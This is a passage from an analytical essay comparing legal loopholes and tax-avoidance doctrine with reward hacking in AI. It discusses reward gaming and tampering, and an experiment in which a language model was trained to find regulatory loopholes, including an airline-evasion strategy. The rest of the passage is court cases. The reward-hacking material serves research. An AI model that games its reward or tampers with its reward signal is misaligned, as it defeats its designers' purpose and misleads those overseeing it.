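Removing an option is now the first step of a policy that earns the full proxy reward. The three rows have the same scores as w, x and z, so the results are the same. The pair is unhackable on these three policies, but it becomes hackable if the man can toss a coin or if his objective includes his wish to take part in the robbery. In this form, manipulation by contraction is an ordinary case of a text that permits something contrary to its purpose. But if the lawmakers do not object to hiding the manuscript, the true reward in the second row is 1 and the inversions disappear, even though the law is still just as manipulable.

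Translating a reward into a law is easier than the reverse. Any reward function defines a law under which the highest-scoring available options are legal. That law follows a ranking, so it isn't manipulable. Duress can't be translated directly into a reward because no ranking of the options generates it, so we had to add the menu to the state. The conversion from wrong world models to reward hacking in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also works in only one direction.

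The law can deny the defence to the man who hid his manuscript only if it considers the options he had earlier. Katz and Sandroni call this an anti-evasion rule, and they show that it gives people an incentive to evade the law earlier. If the law looks back one day, he will hide the manuscript two days ahead. They point out that debtors who give assets to favoured creditors long enough before going bankrupt can often escape the rule against such transfers.

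Only a strict law stops this at every stage. In reward terms, a strict law depends only on the act, not on the state. Katz and Sandroni illustrate the drawback. A criminal threatens to reveal a man's embarrassing secrets unless the man opens his safe, and the man destroys the key. The criminal, enraged, threatens serious violence. If killing the criminal was illegal while the man could still open the safe, then under a law that nobody can evade it is still illegal now, however badly the man is about to be hurt.

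A strict law can also be wrong. The two button-pressing rewards in that paper are unaffected by mistakes about where the agent is, but they still rank the policies in opposite orders. Similarly, a law that doesn't depend on the menu can't be exploited by altering it, but the law may still permit acts contrary to its purpose.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

The two theories rest on different assumptions, so they can't be combined to show that loopholes and reward hacking are inevitable for the same reason. Skalse and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward each rank every policy by expected return. Katz and Sandroni assume nothing about purpose, and they argue that a reasonable law doesn't follow a ranking. A law generated by a reward function is therefore never manipulable in Katz and Sandroni's sense, and a law without a ranking may have no true reward of the kind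 that Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires.

Katz and Sandroni use the three creditors to argue that such a law may have no overall purpose. An anti-evasion rule could stop lender a from bringing b into the case to beat c, but they can't see what principle would justify it, since the law itself puts a first when all three appear. Without a ranking, they say, it is hard to claim that the manoeuvre defeats the law's purpose. This argument is persuasive for the creditors, but less so for the haulier. The town would rather have w than x, which is enough to say that x defeats the law's purpose, even if that purpose doesn't rank every conceivable option.

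The theorem about randomized policies also has little bearing on statutes, because legal verdicts don't apply to mixtures. Katz and Sandroni's options form a finite set, and Skalse and colleagues prove that finite sets of policies almost always have safe proxies that aren't equivalent to the true reward. The town's fee is an example, because its text and purpose rank the four acts differently without reversing any pair. The problem arises only when the haulier's profit is considered.

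Katz and Skalse and colleagues draw very different practical conclusions from their results. Katz concludes that lawyers have no reason to feel bad about using loopholes. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit the policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimizes, or find methods that don't optimize a reward. A designer can restrict a robot's policies by changing the robot, but a town can restrict hauliers mainly by writing another rule, whose text may not match its purpose any better.

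### Tampering and evasion

The law's distinction between avoidance and evasion seems to have a counterpart in machine learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training agents on learned rewards, divides reward hacking into *reward gaming*, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and *reward tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

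Gaming resembles avoidance, since the boat and the haulier both do well under the standard as written. Tampering resembles evasion by concealment. If the haulier hides part of a heavy load under straw, the toll collector applies the correct rule to false information about the load.

| Act | What the purpose requires | What the text requires | What the collector records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two light trips | fee | no fee | no fee |
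| A heavy load hidden under straw | fee | fee | no fee |

Avoidance is a difference between a rule's purpose and its text, while evasion is a difference between what the text requires and what is recorded. The haulier who hid his load still owes the fee, even if the collector recorded something else. An agent in training may have no equivalent debt, because the training process uses only the reward it receives. The text has an equivalent in training only if the designers have separately specified what the reward should have been.

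Skalse and colleagues object to the distinction between gaming and tampering on related grounds. They argue that if the effects of tampering show up in the state, a reward function could in principle forbid all of it, so the distinction is "somewhat imprecise". For example, a robot might stand in a sprinkler so that all its tomatoes appear to be watered. This is gaming if the reward is for tomatoes that look watered, but tampering if the reward is for watered tomatoes and the robot has spoiled its own view of them. A town's rule is written down separately from the collector's ledger, so lawyers seldom have to ask which of the two is the rule.

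*AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies reward hacking by what designers have to repair. Some cases need a better reward, and others need bugs fixed or constraints added in the learning environment. It, too, calls the boundary fuzzy. In the town, rewriting the fee would repair the reward, while fixing a weighbridge that reads low when a cart rolls over it slowly would repair the environment. A haulier who openly drives slowly to get a low reading exploits the environment, but he still owes the fee because his load is over 100 kg.

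*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also equates reward hacking with the use of legal loopholes, but it compares tampering to a corporation trying to influence the legal process directly, rather than to evasion. The haulier would do this by persuading the council to raise the threshold to 200 kg. He would change the text without breaking it, and many people would call that ordinary politics. The 2018 plan describes tampering as bypassing or changing the reward model, so the term covers both comparisons. An agent that corrupts the evidence resembles a tax evader, while one that rewrites the reward resembles a lobbyist, or a forger if it has no right to do so.

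### A shared notion

Value inversion is an obvious candidate for a common definition, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses it to unite reward hacking with errors about the world. It fits the haulier's case once we include his profit. But it is too broad, because it also covers inversions that nobody would act on and the fuel law, where a resident who burns charcoal is only doing what he has to.

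A narrower notion needs three conditions. Call the text or the proxy the *formal standard*, and the purpose or the true reward the *governing standard*. Someone who takes option a exploits the formal standard if there was an available alternative b such that:

1. The formal standard accepts a. A text accepts an act by permitting it, and a reward accepts a policy by scoring it at least as high as b.
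2. The governing standard ranks b above a, and the formal standard doesn't forbid b.
3. Without the formal standard, the person, or the process that trained the agent, would not have settled on a.

The haulier who splits his load meets all three conditions, with w as the alternative. The boat also meets them, with finishing the course as the alternative. The haulier with the small cart fails the third condition.

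The requirement that b be permitted excludes people who obey a bad rule. Suppose the doctor in the German case of 1927 had refused to perform the abortion because the penal code forbade it. The code accepts refusal, a better act was physically possible, and he would have operated without the code. But he would have been obeying the law, not exploiting it. The same is true of the resident who burns charcoal.

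None of the conditions requires knowledge, so the notion includes the haulier who sincerely thinks the town wants lighter loads. They also don't require anyone to be worse off than before. A trained agent usually meets the third condition easily, because most of its behaviour depends on its reward. An exception would be a language model that was already guessing its answers, instead of working them out, before anyone rewarded it for brevity.

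Some unhackable proxies can be exploited in this sense. The cleaning robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0] gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen. If it skips the kitchen to save electricity, it gets the same proxy score as for cleaning all three rooms, but the owner is worse off. Like the haulier, the robot has used a tie in the formal standard to serve another aim, though people might call this an unfinished job rather than a hack. If the robot's objective includes the cost of electricity, the tie becomes an inversion, as the haulier's did when his profit was included.

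The earlier accounts relate to the three conditions differently, depending mostly on whether they include an alternative and a reason for choosing. The psychologists' account includes both, and *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) also uses this account.

| Account | Formal standard accepts the option | Governing standard ranks a permitted alternative higher | Taken because of the formal standard |
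|---|---|---|---|
| L minus P | yes | partly: it condemns the act without asking what else was available | missing |
| Manipulable law (Katz and Sandroni) | yes, depending on the menu | missing | missing |
| Deliberate misreading (Murthy and colleagues) | yes, on some reading of the words | yes: what the speaker meant | yes, and knowingly |
| Hackable pair (Skalse and colleagues) | yes, but ties don't count | yes | missing |
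| Worse than a base policy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | yes | yes, but the alternative is always the base policy | yes, through optimization |
| Policy loophole (Cao) | yes, on some defensible reading | missing | missing |

Two of the accounts have every part and each add one requirement. The deliberate-misreading account requires knowledge of what the speaker meant, and Laidlaw and colleagues require a correlation under the base policy.

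The notion can't cover manipulability. If the makers of the duress law approve of every result, including the one for a man who has hidden his manuscript, the second condition fails and there is nothing to exploit. Katz would think this leaves out the most interesting cases. But somebody who calls the man's conduct a loophole presumably thinks he should have acted differently, and that judgment provides a governing standard. If nobody thinks so, it is more accurate to say that the law depends on the menu. The theorems about manipulability are still useful because they show that people can often create a menu under which the formal standard accepts what they want.

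The conditions also don't specify how large the loss must be, so anyone using the definition to assign blame or rewrite a rule would want to require a minimum loss, as Skalse and colleagues suggest for hackability.

### Published comparisons

Other writers have compared loopholes with reward hacking, mostly in passing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the word "loopholes" both for technically legal violations of the spirit of the law and for flaws in a reward function. It criticizes the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they unfairly blame an agent for correctly optimizing a flawed objective. Its test for such flaws is to find two driving trajectories that the reward function and the designer's preferences rank differently. This test agrees with the first two conditions, and the paper's criticism of blaming the agent supports leaving knowledge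 out of the third.

*LegalSim* (2025), which simulates litigation between AI agents, likewise treats "legal but harmful" strategies as a form of reward hacking. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which classifies ways around the EU's AI Act, makes the comparison from the legal side. It cites work that describes the Act's computing-power thresholds as a proxy measure that developers can game, and reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier regards tax lawyers and accountants who look for loopholes as an industry of hackers.

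Contract law offers a more developed comparison. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) treat a reward function as part of an incomplete contract between a developer and a language model. A complete contract would align the model's behaviour with the developer's aims in every situation, but nobody can foresee or describe every situation, so real contracts have loopholes. This fits J. Crew's loan agreement and the gap account generally, but not manipulability. The duress law can be complete as a list of instructions, specifying a result for every possible menu, and a man can still change what is legal by changing his menu. Stanczak and colleagues also warn against taking the contract metaphor so literally that alignment becomes a matter of filling in missing terms.

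The closest comparison is an experiment by Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026). In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, they call regulations "structurally similar to reward functions", because regulations set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions but only partly specify their intent. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them from real rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. They removed the later amendments and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, to write strategies that would score well. Another model simulated the results. Whenever a strategy successfully exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to the rules to prohibit it. Strategies that violated a patch earned no reward, and the rest earned more for better outcomes.

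This is very nearly "profit if permitted". It also shows why a regulation alone is not yet like a reward function. In the airline setting, a traveller got one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Those points came from the researchers' scoring rubric, not the airline's contract, and without them the model would have had nothing to maximize.

The trained model's strategies matched 61 percent of the removed amendments, while the same number of strategies from the untrained model matched 54 percent. The researchers never asked for loopholes in the instructions, so the score seems to have led the model to at least some of them, as the third condition requires, though the untrained model could already produce many.

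The other two conditions are harder to check. Liu and colleagues infer the governing standard from later amendments. They count a strategy as a known loophole if it uses a weakness that an amendment closed. This is practical, but an amendment shows what the authorities later objected to, which may differ from the original rule's purpose. About 13 percent of the distinct strategies in the historical settings matched no amendment, and these could be new loopholes or harmless conduct.

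It is also unclear whether every strategy stayed within the text. The air travel strategy is to buy a ticket that connects at the traveller's real destination, skip the last leg, take only hand luggage, and keep frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. The advice about accounts looks more like evasion than avoidance, since its purpose, as Liu and colleagues read it, is to hide from the airline's system for detecting skipped legs.

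When asked to review its own strategies, the model identified only 37 percent of its loopholes as exploits. Its answers may not reveal everything it represents, but a definition that required it to know it was exploiting a loophole would be hard to apply to the other 63 percent. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring rubric by up to 20, the first loophole took longer to appear, but the model still found most of the historical ones. We should expect this if those strategies mostly incurred no penalty, just as a larger fine for evasion doesn't affect a haulier who makes two light trips.

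## How courts decide which purpose a permitted act defeats

The machine-learning definitions assume that a true reward already exists. But a judge has to establish a rule's purpose before deciding whether an act defeats it, and the parties usually disagree about what that purpose is. In the 1935 U.S. Supreme Court case *Gregory v. Helvering*, the parties agreed on the facts and disputed only the purpose of a tax exemption.

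### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all 5,000 shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which had cost her $350,000. United in turn owned 1,000 shares in the Monitor Securities Corporation, and in 1928 it had the chance to sell them at a large profit. If it had done so, United would have owed tax on the gain, and Gregory would have owed a surtax when she took the profit out as a dividend. She chose another route:

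- On 18 September 1928, she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
- On 20 September, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. (The Supreme Court's account puts this a day later.)
- On 24 September, she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares as its only asset, and sold them for $133,333.33.

Averill never did any other business. Under the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder who received shares as part of a "plan of reorganization" owed no tax at that point. The Act's definition of a reorganization included any transfer of assets from one company to another if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred assets to Averill, and United's only shareholder controlled Averill, so the transaction met every condition.

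On this reading, Gregory owed nothing when she received the Averill shares and owed tax only on her gain when she wound the company up. The Monitor shares made up about 16 percent of United's assets, so she subtracted the same proportion of her original $350,000, or $57,325.45, from the sale price. She reported the remaining $76,007.88 as a capital gain. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue treated the full $133,333.33 as a dividend from United and demanded another $10,678.16.

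In *Gregory v. Commissioner* (1932), the Board of Tax Appeals initially ruled for Gregory. It held that Averill was a real company despite its short life, and that a statute "so meticulously drafted" left judges little room to depart from its literal meaning.

Judge Learned Hand reversed this decision in the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He agreed with the Board that a wish to avoid tax was irrelevant, and wrote that nobody has even a patriotic duty to pay more than necessary. But he thought a sentence can mean more than its separate words, and he looked for the exemption's purpose in three places. Committee reports from 1924, when Congress first enacted the definition, stated that the exemption would keep tax from preventing "ordinary business transactions". Courts had already refused to treat certain sales as mergers, even though they fitted a neighbouring definition word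 for word. Other sections of the Act taxed transactions by their effect, for example when cancelling shares amounted to paying a dividend. Hand concluded that a reorganization had to happen for reasons connected with running the business.

The Supreme Court upheld the ruling against Gregory. It set her motive aside and asked whether what she had done was "the thing which the statute intended". The exemption was for plans to reorganize a company's business, and this plan only transferred shares to Gregory so that she could sell them. The Court accepted that she had followed the terms of the statute's definition of a reorganization, but held that the transaction was outside the statute's plain intent.

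The Court could consistently ignore Gregory's tax motive and rely on her lack of a business purpose, because a person can have both a tax motive and a business purpose. An owner who splits a working company in two partly to save tax still has a reorganization. Gregory had no reason to create Averill except the tax rule. The Court's reasoning here resembles the third condition of the shared definition of exploitation, which requires that the person would not have acted this way without the formal standard.

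The Court used purpose to decide what "reorganization" covered, so on its reading Gregory's transaction was not in L. American judges later drew heavily on this case to develop the economic substance and step-transaction doctrines. Courts in Europe, Canada and the UK can instead accept that a scheme satisfies the words of a tax rule and then deny the tax advantage on a separate ground.

### Abuse in European VAT law

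In *Halifax and Others* (2006), the European Court of Justice's separate ground was the principle that nobody may rely on European law for abusive ends. The case concerned value added tax (VAT). A business that charges its customers VAT can generally deduct the VAT it pays to suppliers, but most of a bank's services are exempt, so a bank can deduct very little. Halifax, a British bank, needed to build call centres on four sites but could recover less than 5 percent of the VAT it paid.

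Halifax lent the money for three of the sites to a subsidiary, Leeds Development. That company paid another subsidiary, County, to arrange the work, and County hired independent builders. On 29 February 2000, £44.8 million passed from Halifax through Leeds Development to County, including more than £6.6 million of VAT. Leeds Development then claimed almost £6.7 million back from the tax authority. It had done a little taxable work for Halifax, and it delayed its exempt property deals until 6 April, after the tax year ended. If Halifax had paid the builders directly, it would have recovered less than £330,000 of £6.6 million in VAT.

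According to the Court, an abusive practice exists only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The transactions satisfy the formal conditions of the tax rules but produce a tax advantage that is contrary to the purpose of those rules.
2. Objective factors show that the essential aim of the transactions is to obtain a tax advantage.

The Court inferred the purpose from how VAT works. Deduction exists to relieve businesses of VAT on their taxable activities, so that the tax is neutral between activities. Letting a company deduct VAT that it could not have deducted in its "normal commercial operations" would defeat this purpose.

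The second condition concerns the aim of the transactions, which a court can judge from how artificial they are and how the parties are connected. If the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage, the prohibition doesn't apply. The Halifax companies argued that their transactions served commercial purposes, and pointed out that the subsidiaries would earn profits. Leeds Development expected to make £180,000 and a third subsidiary £85,000. But the British tribunal had already concluded from the directors' evidence that the subsidiaries took part only to avoid VAT.

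The judgment doesn't assign the burden of proof. National courts apply their own rules of evidence, as long as these don't undermine European law, so the burden may differ between countries.

The British government had also argued that a transaction with no aim except avoiding VAT was not a "supply". Accepting this argument would have resolved the case much as the American judges resolved Gregory's. The European judges rejected it because a transaction's aim doesn't affect whether it is a supply. The scheme therefore stayed inside L, and the judges denied the deduction because the result was outside P.

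### Misuse and abuse in Canada

Canada has had a statutory general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Before then, Parliament closed loopholes one at a time, and the increasingly complicated rules created new loopholes. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue fell $1.2 billion short of the forecast, and officials attributed most of the shortfall to companies' unexpected use of losses from earlier years.

Past losses were also the issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling drug company had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but no income to use them against. Canadian law lets a company carry losses forward unless somebody acquires control of it and it doesn't continue the same or a similar business. "Control" means enough votes to elect most of the directors.

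An investor, Matco, paid nearly $3 million for a debenture convertible into 35 percent of the company's votes and all its non-voting shares. Under an agreement, the company needed Matco's consent to do almost anything other than consider the new business Matco found for it. The company moved its old assets and liabilities to a new parent. Matco then found a fund manager who wanted to invest in high-yield debt, and in 2009 the company raised over $100 million from the public to do this. The company set nearly $65 million of its old deductions against the new income. By the final appeal, everyone accepted that Matco had never acquired control in the statutory sense.

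A Canadian court asks three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction? For transactions of this period, the question was whether the taxpayer acted primarily for the tax benefit.
3. Was the transaction abusive, meaning that its result frustrated the "object, spirit and purpose" of the provisions the taxpayer relied on or got round?

Under an earlier decision, *Canada Trustco* (2005), the taxpayer must disprove the first two points and the tax authority must establish the third. Motive matters for the second point. For the third, the court compares the result with the provision's rationale, and the abuse must be clear. To find that rationale, judges may draw on the provision's wording, its place in the Act, its legislative history and other outside evidence. The Supreme Court stressed that they are looking for the reason behind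 a provision, which may be broader than the means Parliament chose.

Parliament made the rule stricter in 2024. For the second question, the tax benefit now only has to be one of the main purposes. Judges must also treat a significant lack of economic substance as an important sign of abuse.

The judges in *Deans Knight* had the same statute and the same facts, but they described the purpose of the restriction differently:

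| Judges | Purpose of the restriction on losses | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Court | To stop newcomers from manipulating a company's losses through effective control of its actions | No |
| Federal Court of Appeal | To restrict losses once someone has actual control of the company's actions, through votes or otherwise | Yes |
| Supreme Court, seven judges | To stop unrelated parties from acquiring a company in order to use its losses against income from another business | Yes |
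| Supreme Court, Justice Côté dissenting | To restrict losses once someone has acquired control through votes | No |

Judges can agree on a purpose and still disagree about whether an act defeats it. The first two purposes are nearly the same. The Court of Appeal largely accepted the Tax Court's approach, and changed "effective" to "actual" because "effective" had caused confusion. But the Tax Court thought the company had taken part freely, while the Court of Appeal saw no realistic chance that the company would refuse Matco's proposal.

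Côté disagreed more fundamentally, because Parliament had used a broader test of control, based on influence in practice, elsewhere in the Act but not here. She argued that when a carefully drafted provision leaves a highly foreseeable gap, the gap is probably deliberate, and using it is not abuse. This is close to the awareness check that Chung and Fortnow found in other cases. The majority replied that Parliament chose to count votes because a clear benchmark gives certainty to the many businesses whose deals have nothing to do with tax. On this view, a legislator can choose a simple condition for good reasons without approving of everything it allows.

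The majority's explanation seems more plausible for a scheme this elaborate, but the evidence does not settle the question. The accounting firm EY points out that Parliament later added a section to stop such planning. The tax authority could argue that the new section confirmed what Parliament had always wanted, while the company could treat it as an admission that the old law allowed the scheme.

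### Double reasonableness in the UK

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, sets two conditions:

1. It would be reasonable to conclude that obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of the arrangements.
2. The arrangements are abusive, meaning that entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions.

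Lawyers call the second condition the double reasonableness test because it refers to reasonableness twice. A judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still uphold it if somebody else could reasonably disagree.

One way to express this formally is to let V be the set of reasonable views about a tax provision, and $P_v$ the set of acts that are a reasonable course of action on view v. An act a is then abusive if

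$$a \notin P_v \text{ for every } v \in V$$

Suppose some people reasonably think the town charges for heavy loads to make everyone who moves heavy goods pay, while others reasonably think it does so to protect the road surface. Splitting a 150 kg consignment is unacceptable on the first view but sensible on the second, so it is not abusive. If the council had announced when it passed the rule that the fee was only meant to share costs, the second view would no longer be reasonable, and splitting the load would be abusive. This resembles Cao's annotation conflict, in which a benchmark's official answer contradicts a policy on every defensible reading.

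HMRC has to prove that the arrangements are abusive and that its adjustment of the tax is just and reasonable. The court must consider any HMRC guidance approved by an independent advisory panel, as well as the panel's opinion on the arrangements. It may also consider public statements and established practice from the time. Under the Act, relevant considerations include whether the results fit the principles and policy objectives of the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangements were meant to exploit shortcomings in the provisions. Motive is therefore relevant to both conditions, although the first depends on what it would be reasonable to conclude about the purpose and does not require an admission.

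The tests differ most when someone has mixed motives. Suppose the haulier splits his load partly to save the fee and partly to spare an old horse. Under the European test, he would probably be safe, because his conduct has another credible explanation. Under the UK rule and the current Canadian one, saving the fee could still be one of his main purposes, so the court would then consider abuse. The haulier whose cart holds only 80 kg should be safe under all three, since the fee doesn't influence how he carries the goods.

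### Doubts about purpose

Textualists object that a statute has no purpose that judges can apply apart from its words. Polito (2014), in *Helvering v. Gregory*, argues that a complicated tax statute records a delicate compromise, and that courts are most faithful to that compromise when they enforce the statute's language literally. He thinks Hand upset such a compromise by adding a requirement that Congress had not enacted. Polito doesn't want courts to overturn the decision now, because people rely on settled interpretations and Congress has left the requirement in place despite many chances to remove it.

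The objection has some force against *Gregory*. The Supreme Court reasoned that the transfer had to be part of a plan to reorganize a business, but the Act already defined "reorganization" without mentioning business. A textualist can say that the Court replaced the word's defined meaning with its ordinary one.

More generally, a legislature's purpose can be hard to identify because legislators with different aims can all vote for the same words, and the result may depend on the order of the votes. The law school in Katz's example ended up with no fine for late marking, although tolerating late marking was not the faculty's purpose.

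Hand answered that detailed drafting narrows the room for interpretation but never removes the need for context. The committee reports support his position, because they gave a reason for the exemption and Gregory's transaction had no connection with it. He therefore wasn't relying only on his own opinion of good tax policy. The textualist objection is stronger when judges have only a general sense of fairness to go on, or when the two sides bargained for the words themselves, as Côté believed in *Deans Knight*.

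Katz and Sandroni raised a different doubt when discussing the three creditors: without a single ranking, it is hard to justify an anti-evasion rule by appealing to the law's overall purpose. Such rules also make the law less responsive to people's circumstances as soon as they apply. Katz and Sandroni say the compensating benefit is hard to specify, and they leave open how to evaluate laws that don't maximize anything.

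One reply is that a provision can have a purpose even if the legal system has none. None of the three tests requires a court to identify the purpose of the law as a whole. The European test refers to the purpose of the VAT provisions, and the Canadian judges looked for the reason behind one restriction on losses. Katz and Sandroni's own model allows for this, since each doctrine in it follows a ranking. However, they assume this to isolate the effect of combining doctrines, and they have not shown that real provisions have clear purposes.

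The reply also works less well when two provisions conflict. With the three creditors, a court could fully understand the purpose of each priority rule and still not know which should prevail. The Canadian majority avoided this problem by treating the relief for losses and its restriction as parts of one scheme. Under that scheme, relief belongs to the taxpayer who suffered the loss, and a company with new owners and a new business is in effect a different taxpayer.

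Another reply is that a court doesn't need a complete ranking, because it only has to compare what the taxpayer did with one alternative. The Commissioner compared Gregory's transaction with an ordinary dividend. Even if the law's preferences form a cycle, they still rank any two options.

But if they do form a cycle, the choice of alternative can decide the case. In the law school's vote, each of the three options loses to one of the others, so a critic who can choose the alternative can condemn any of them. This reply therefore needs some independent way to choose it.

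### Reasonable conduct as the baseline

Courts usually choose the alternative by asking what people in the taxpayer's position would ordinarily have done. United would have paid a dividend, and Halifax would have bought the work from the builders. In *Deans Knight*, the fund manager would have formed a new company, which would have had no old losses to deduct. These alternatives play the same role as the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, and they raise the same problem of who chooses them.

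Ordinary conduct can also change. If every bank bought its buildings through subsidiaries, it would be harder to say that Halifax had departed from normal commercial operations. Under the UK rule, established practice can therefore count in the taxpayer's favour, particularly if HMRC had accepted it. A haulier who had openly split his loads for years without complaint would have a similar argument, even though the town would have lost its fee each time.

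In terms of the shared definition, a court condemns act a if it can identify a baseline b that the purpose ranks above a:

$$b \succ a$$

The relation ≻ is partial because the court has evidence about some pairs of options and none about most others. Judges infer the relation from wording, reports and practice, and may disagree about it, as they did in Canada. Skalse and colleagues' true reward, by contrast, ranks every pair.

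A partial ranking can show that a rule and its purpose conflict, because one inversion is enough. But showing that a rule has no loopholes would require comparing every permitted act with the permitted alternatives, including acts nobody has thought of yet. Courts never produce a ranking that complete, because they examine only the schemes that come before them.

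## Looking through form to substance and reclassifying acts afterwards

A court that has compared a scheme with an ordinary alternative sometimes goes further and holds that the two are the same for tax purposes. Lawyers call this looking through the form of a transaction to its substance. The idea is that acts with the same economic effect should be treated the same, however the people involved describe them. On this view, the toll collector could treat the haulier's two 75 kg trips as one 150 kg load.

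### Replacing one description with another

The collector in this example leaves the fee and the 100 kg threshold alone. He changes only the category to which the two trips belong. To write this formally, let d be a *description map*, which assigns each act a to a legal category, and let r be the rule, which sets a fee for each category. The fee for an act is then

$$r(d(a))$$

The rule depends only on the act's category. Under the ordinary map d, the two trips are "light loads" and the fee is 0. A court that looks to substance replaces d with another map, d′, under which they are a "heavy load" and the fee is 10. Making the two trips without paying is in L under d but not under d′, though nobody has amended the rule.

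If e(a) is the economic effect of an act, the principle behind the new map is

$$e(a) = e(b) \implies d'(a) = d'(b)$$

Somebody has to decide which effects e includes. If it includes only the weight of goods that enters the town, one heavy trip and two light ones have the same effect, but if it also includes strain on the road surface, they differ. If it includes everything, no two acts have the same effect and the principle never applies. The fee has to be left out of e, because otherwise a scheme that saves the fee would always have a different effect from one that doesn't.

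Most schemes also only roughly match the transaction they replace. Two trips an hour apart are much like one trip, and adding an hour between them hardly matters. But after enough added hours the trips are a year apart, and nobody would call them a single load. A court therefore has to set a cutoff somewhere, and hauliers can then plan around it as they did around the old one.

Legislators sometimes write the replacement map themselves. Katz and Sandroni mention an American rule against "structuring", which means breaking a currency transaction into artificially small units, as the haulier does with goods, to avoid a reporting requirement.

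### The American test of economic substance

American courts developed the economic substance doctrine from *Gregory v. Helvering*, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Effect:** apart from federal income tax, the transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way.
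- **Purpose:** apart from federal income tax, the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

A transaction that fails either condition loses its tax benefits. Under a similar rule, the haulier who splits his load only to save the fee would fail both, because he gains nothing except the saved fee and pays for an extra trip. The haulier whose cart holds only 80 kg would pass, because he needs two trips to deliver the goods.

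Neither condition refers to the purpose of the tax provision the taxpayer relied on. The word "relevant" is therefore important, because some tax reliefs exist to encourage people to do things that would make no economic sense without them. A court that applied the two conditions to every transaction would take those reliefs away. The section does not list the relevant transactions. It requires only that courts decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section.

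### Project Soy

The Tenth Circuit decided *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) on the meaning of "relevant". Liberty Global, a company based in Denver, controlled a Belgian telecommunications group through foreign subsidiaries. After the 2017 tax reform, American owners paid tax each year on certain earnings of their foreign companies, and an American company could deduct dividends from a foreign one. But the annual tax applied only if the foreign company still had an American owner on the last day of its tax year. If the owner sold before then, that year's earnings could escape the annual tax and still support the deduction.

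Liberty Global and its advisers designed a scheme around this mismatch and called it Project Soy. In December 2018, the group carried out four steps within four days:

1. The Belgian operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares, which gave its holding company a claim against it for billions of dollars.
2. The holding company bought a financing subsidiary from the operating company for $4.
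3. The operating company changed its legal form. American tax law had treated it as part of the holding company, so debts between the two had not existed for tax purposes. Now they did, and the holding company had about $4.8 billion of new earnings on paper.
4. A Liberty Global affiliate sold its stake in the holding company to Liberty Global's own British parent, at a gain of $2.4 billion.

Because the holding company now had enough earnings, Liberty Global could treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

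Liberty Global admitted that steps 1 to 3 did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. The government did not dispute that the scheme complied mechanically with the tax code. The company argued only that the economic substance doctrine wasn't relevant.

The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one in April 2026. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend. It treated the four steps as one transaction, although some of them might have been ordinary business choices on their own, because otherwise tax advisers could protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps. Disregarding steps 1 to 3 eliminated the paper earnings and made the $2.4 billion gain taxable.

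Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine helps courts interpret words such as "loss", "interest" and "reorganization", whose meaning depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive, but has no role where the code lets taxpayers choose, for example, when to make a sale or how to classify a company. She therefore examined each step separately. The gain on the sale was real, and she pointed out that if the sale had taken place on the last day of the tax year, the government would have accepted the step 3 earnings as real and taxed them.

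Eid would let a court replace the description map d only for categories that are economic to begin with. The majority would allow it for any category if the result conflicts with what Congress intended. Eid's approach makes the outcome easier to predict, but it leaves formal categories open to combinations that nobody foresaw. The majority's approach requires a court to know what Congress intended, which was easier than usual here because on appeal Liberty Global didn't contest the trial judge's account of it. The decision therefore gives little guidance for disputes like *Deans Knight*, where judges disagreed about the purpose itself.

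### Where the courts stand on relevance

The United States Tax Court had considered the question five months earlier. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, Jones (2025) described a Texan eye surgeon who set up small insurance companies that he controlled. Over four years, his businesses paid these companies just over $4.5 million in premiums, which they deducted. The businesses also kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks, for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. The Tax Court held that it had to decide whether the doctrine was relevant before applying it, and that the doctrine was relevant here.

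The Tax Court wrote that relevance is "not coextensive with" the two conditions, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025). The trial judge in *Liberty Global* had found no separate threshold, while the Tenth Circuit majority called the issue "a red herring". An industry group supporting Liberty Global counted four competing standards, according to Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*.

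| Who proposed it | When is the doctrine relevant? |
|---|---|
| Trial judge in *Liberty Global* | When a taxpayer seeks unintended tax benefits through transactions with no economic purpose except saving tax |
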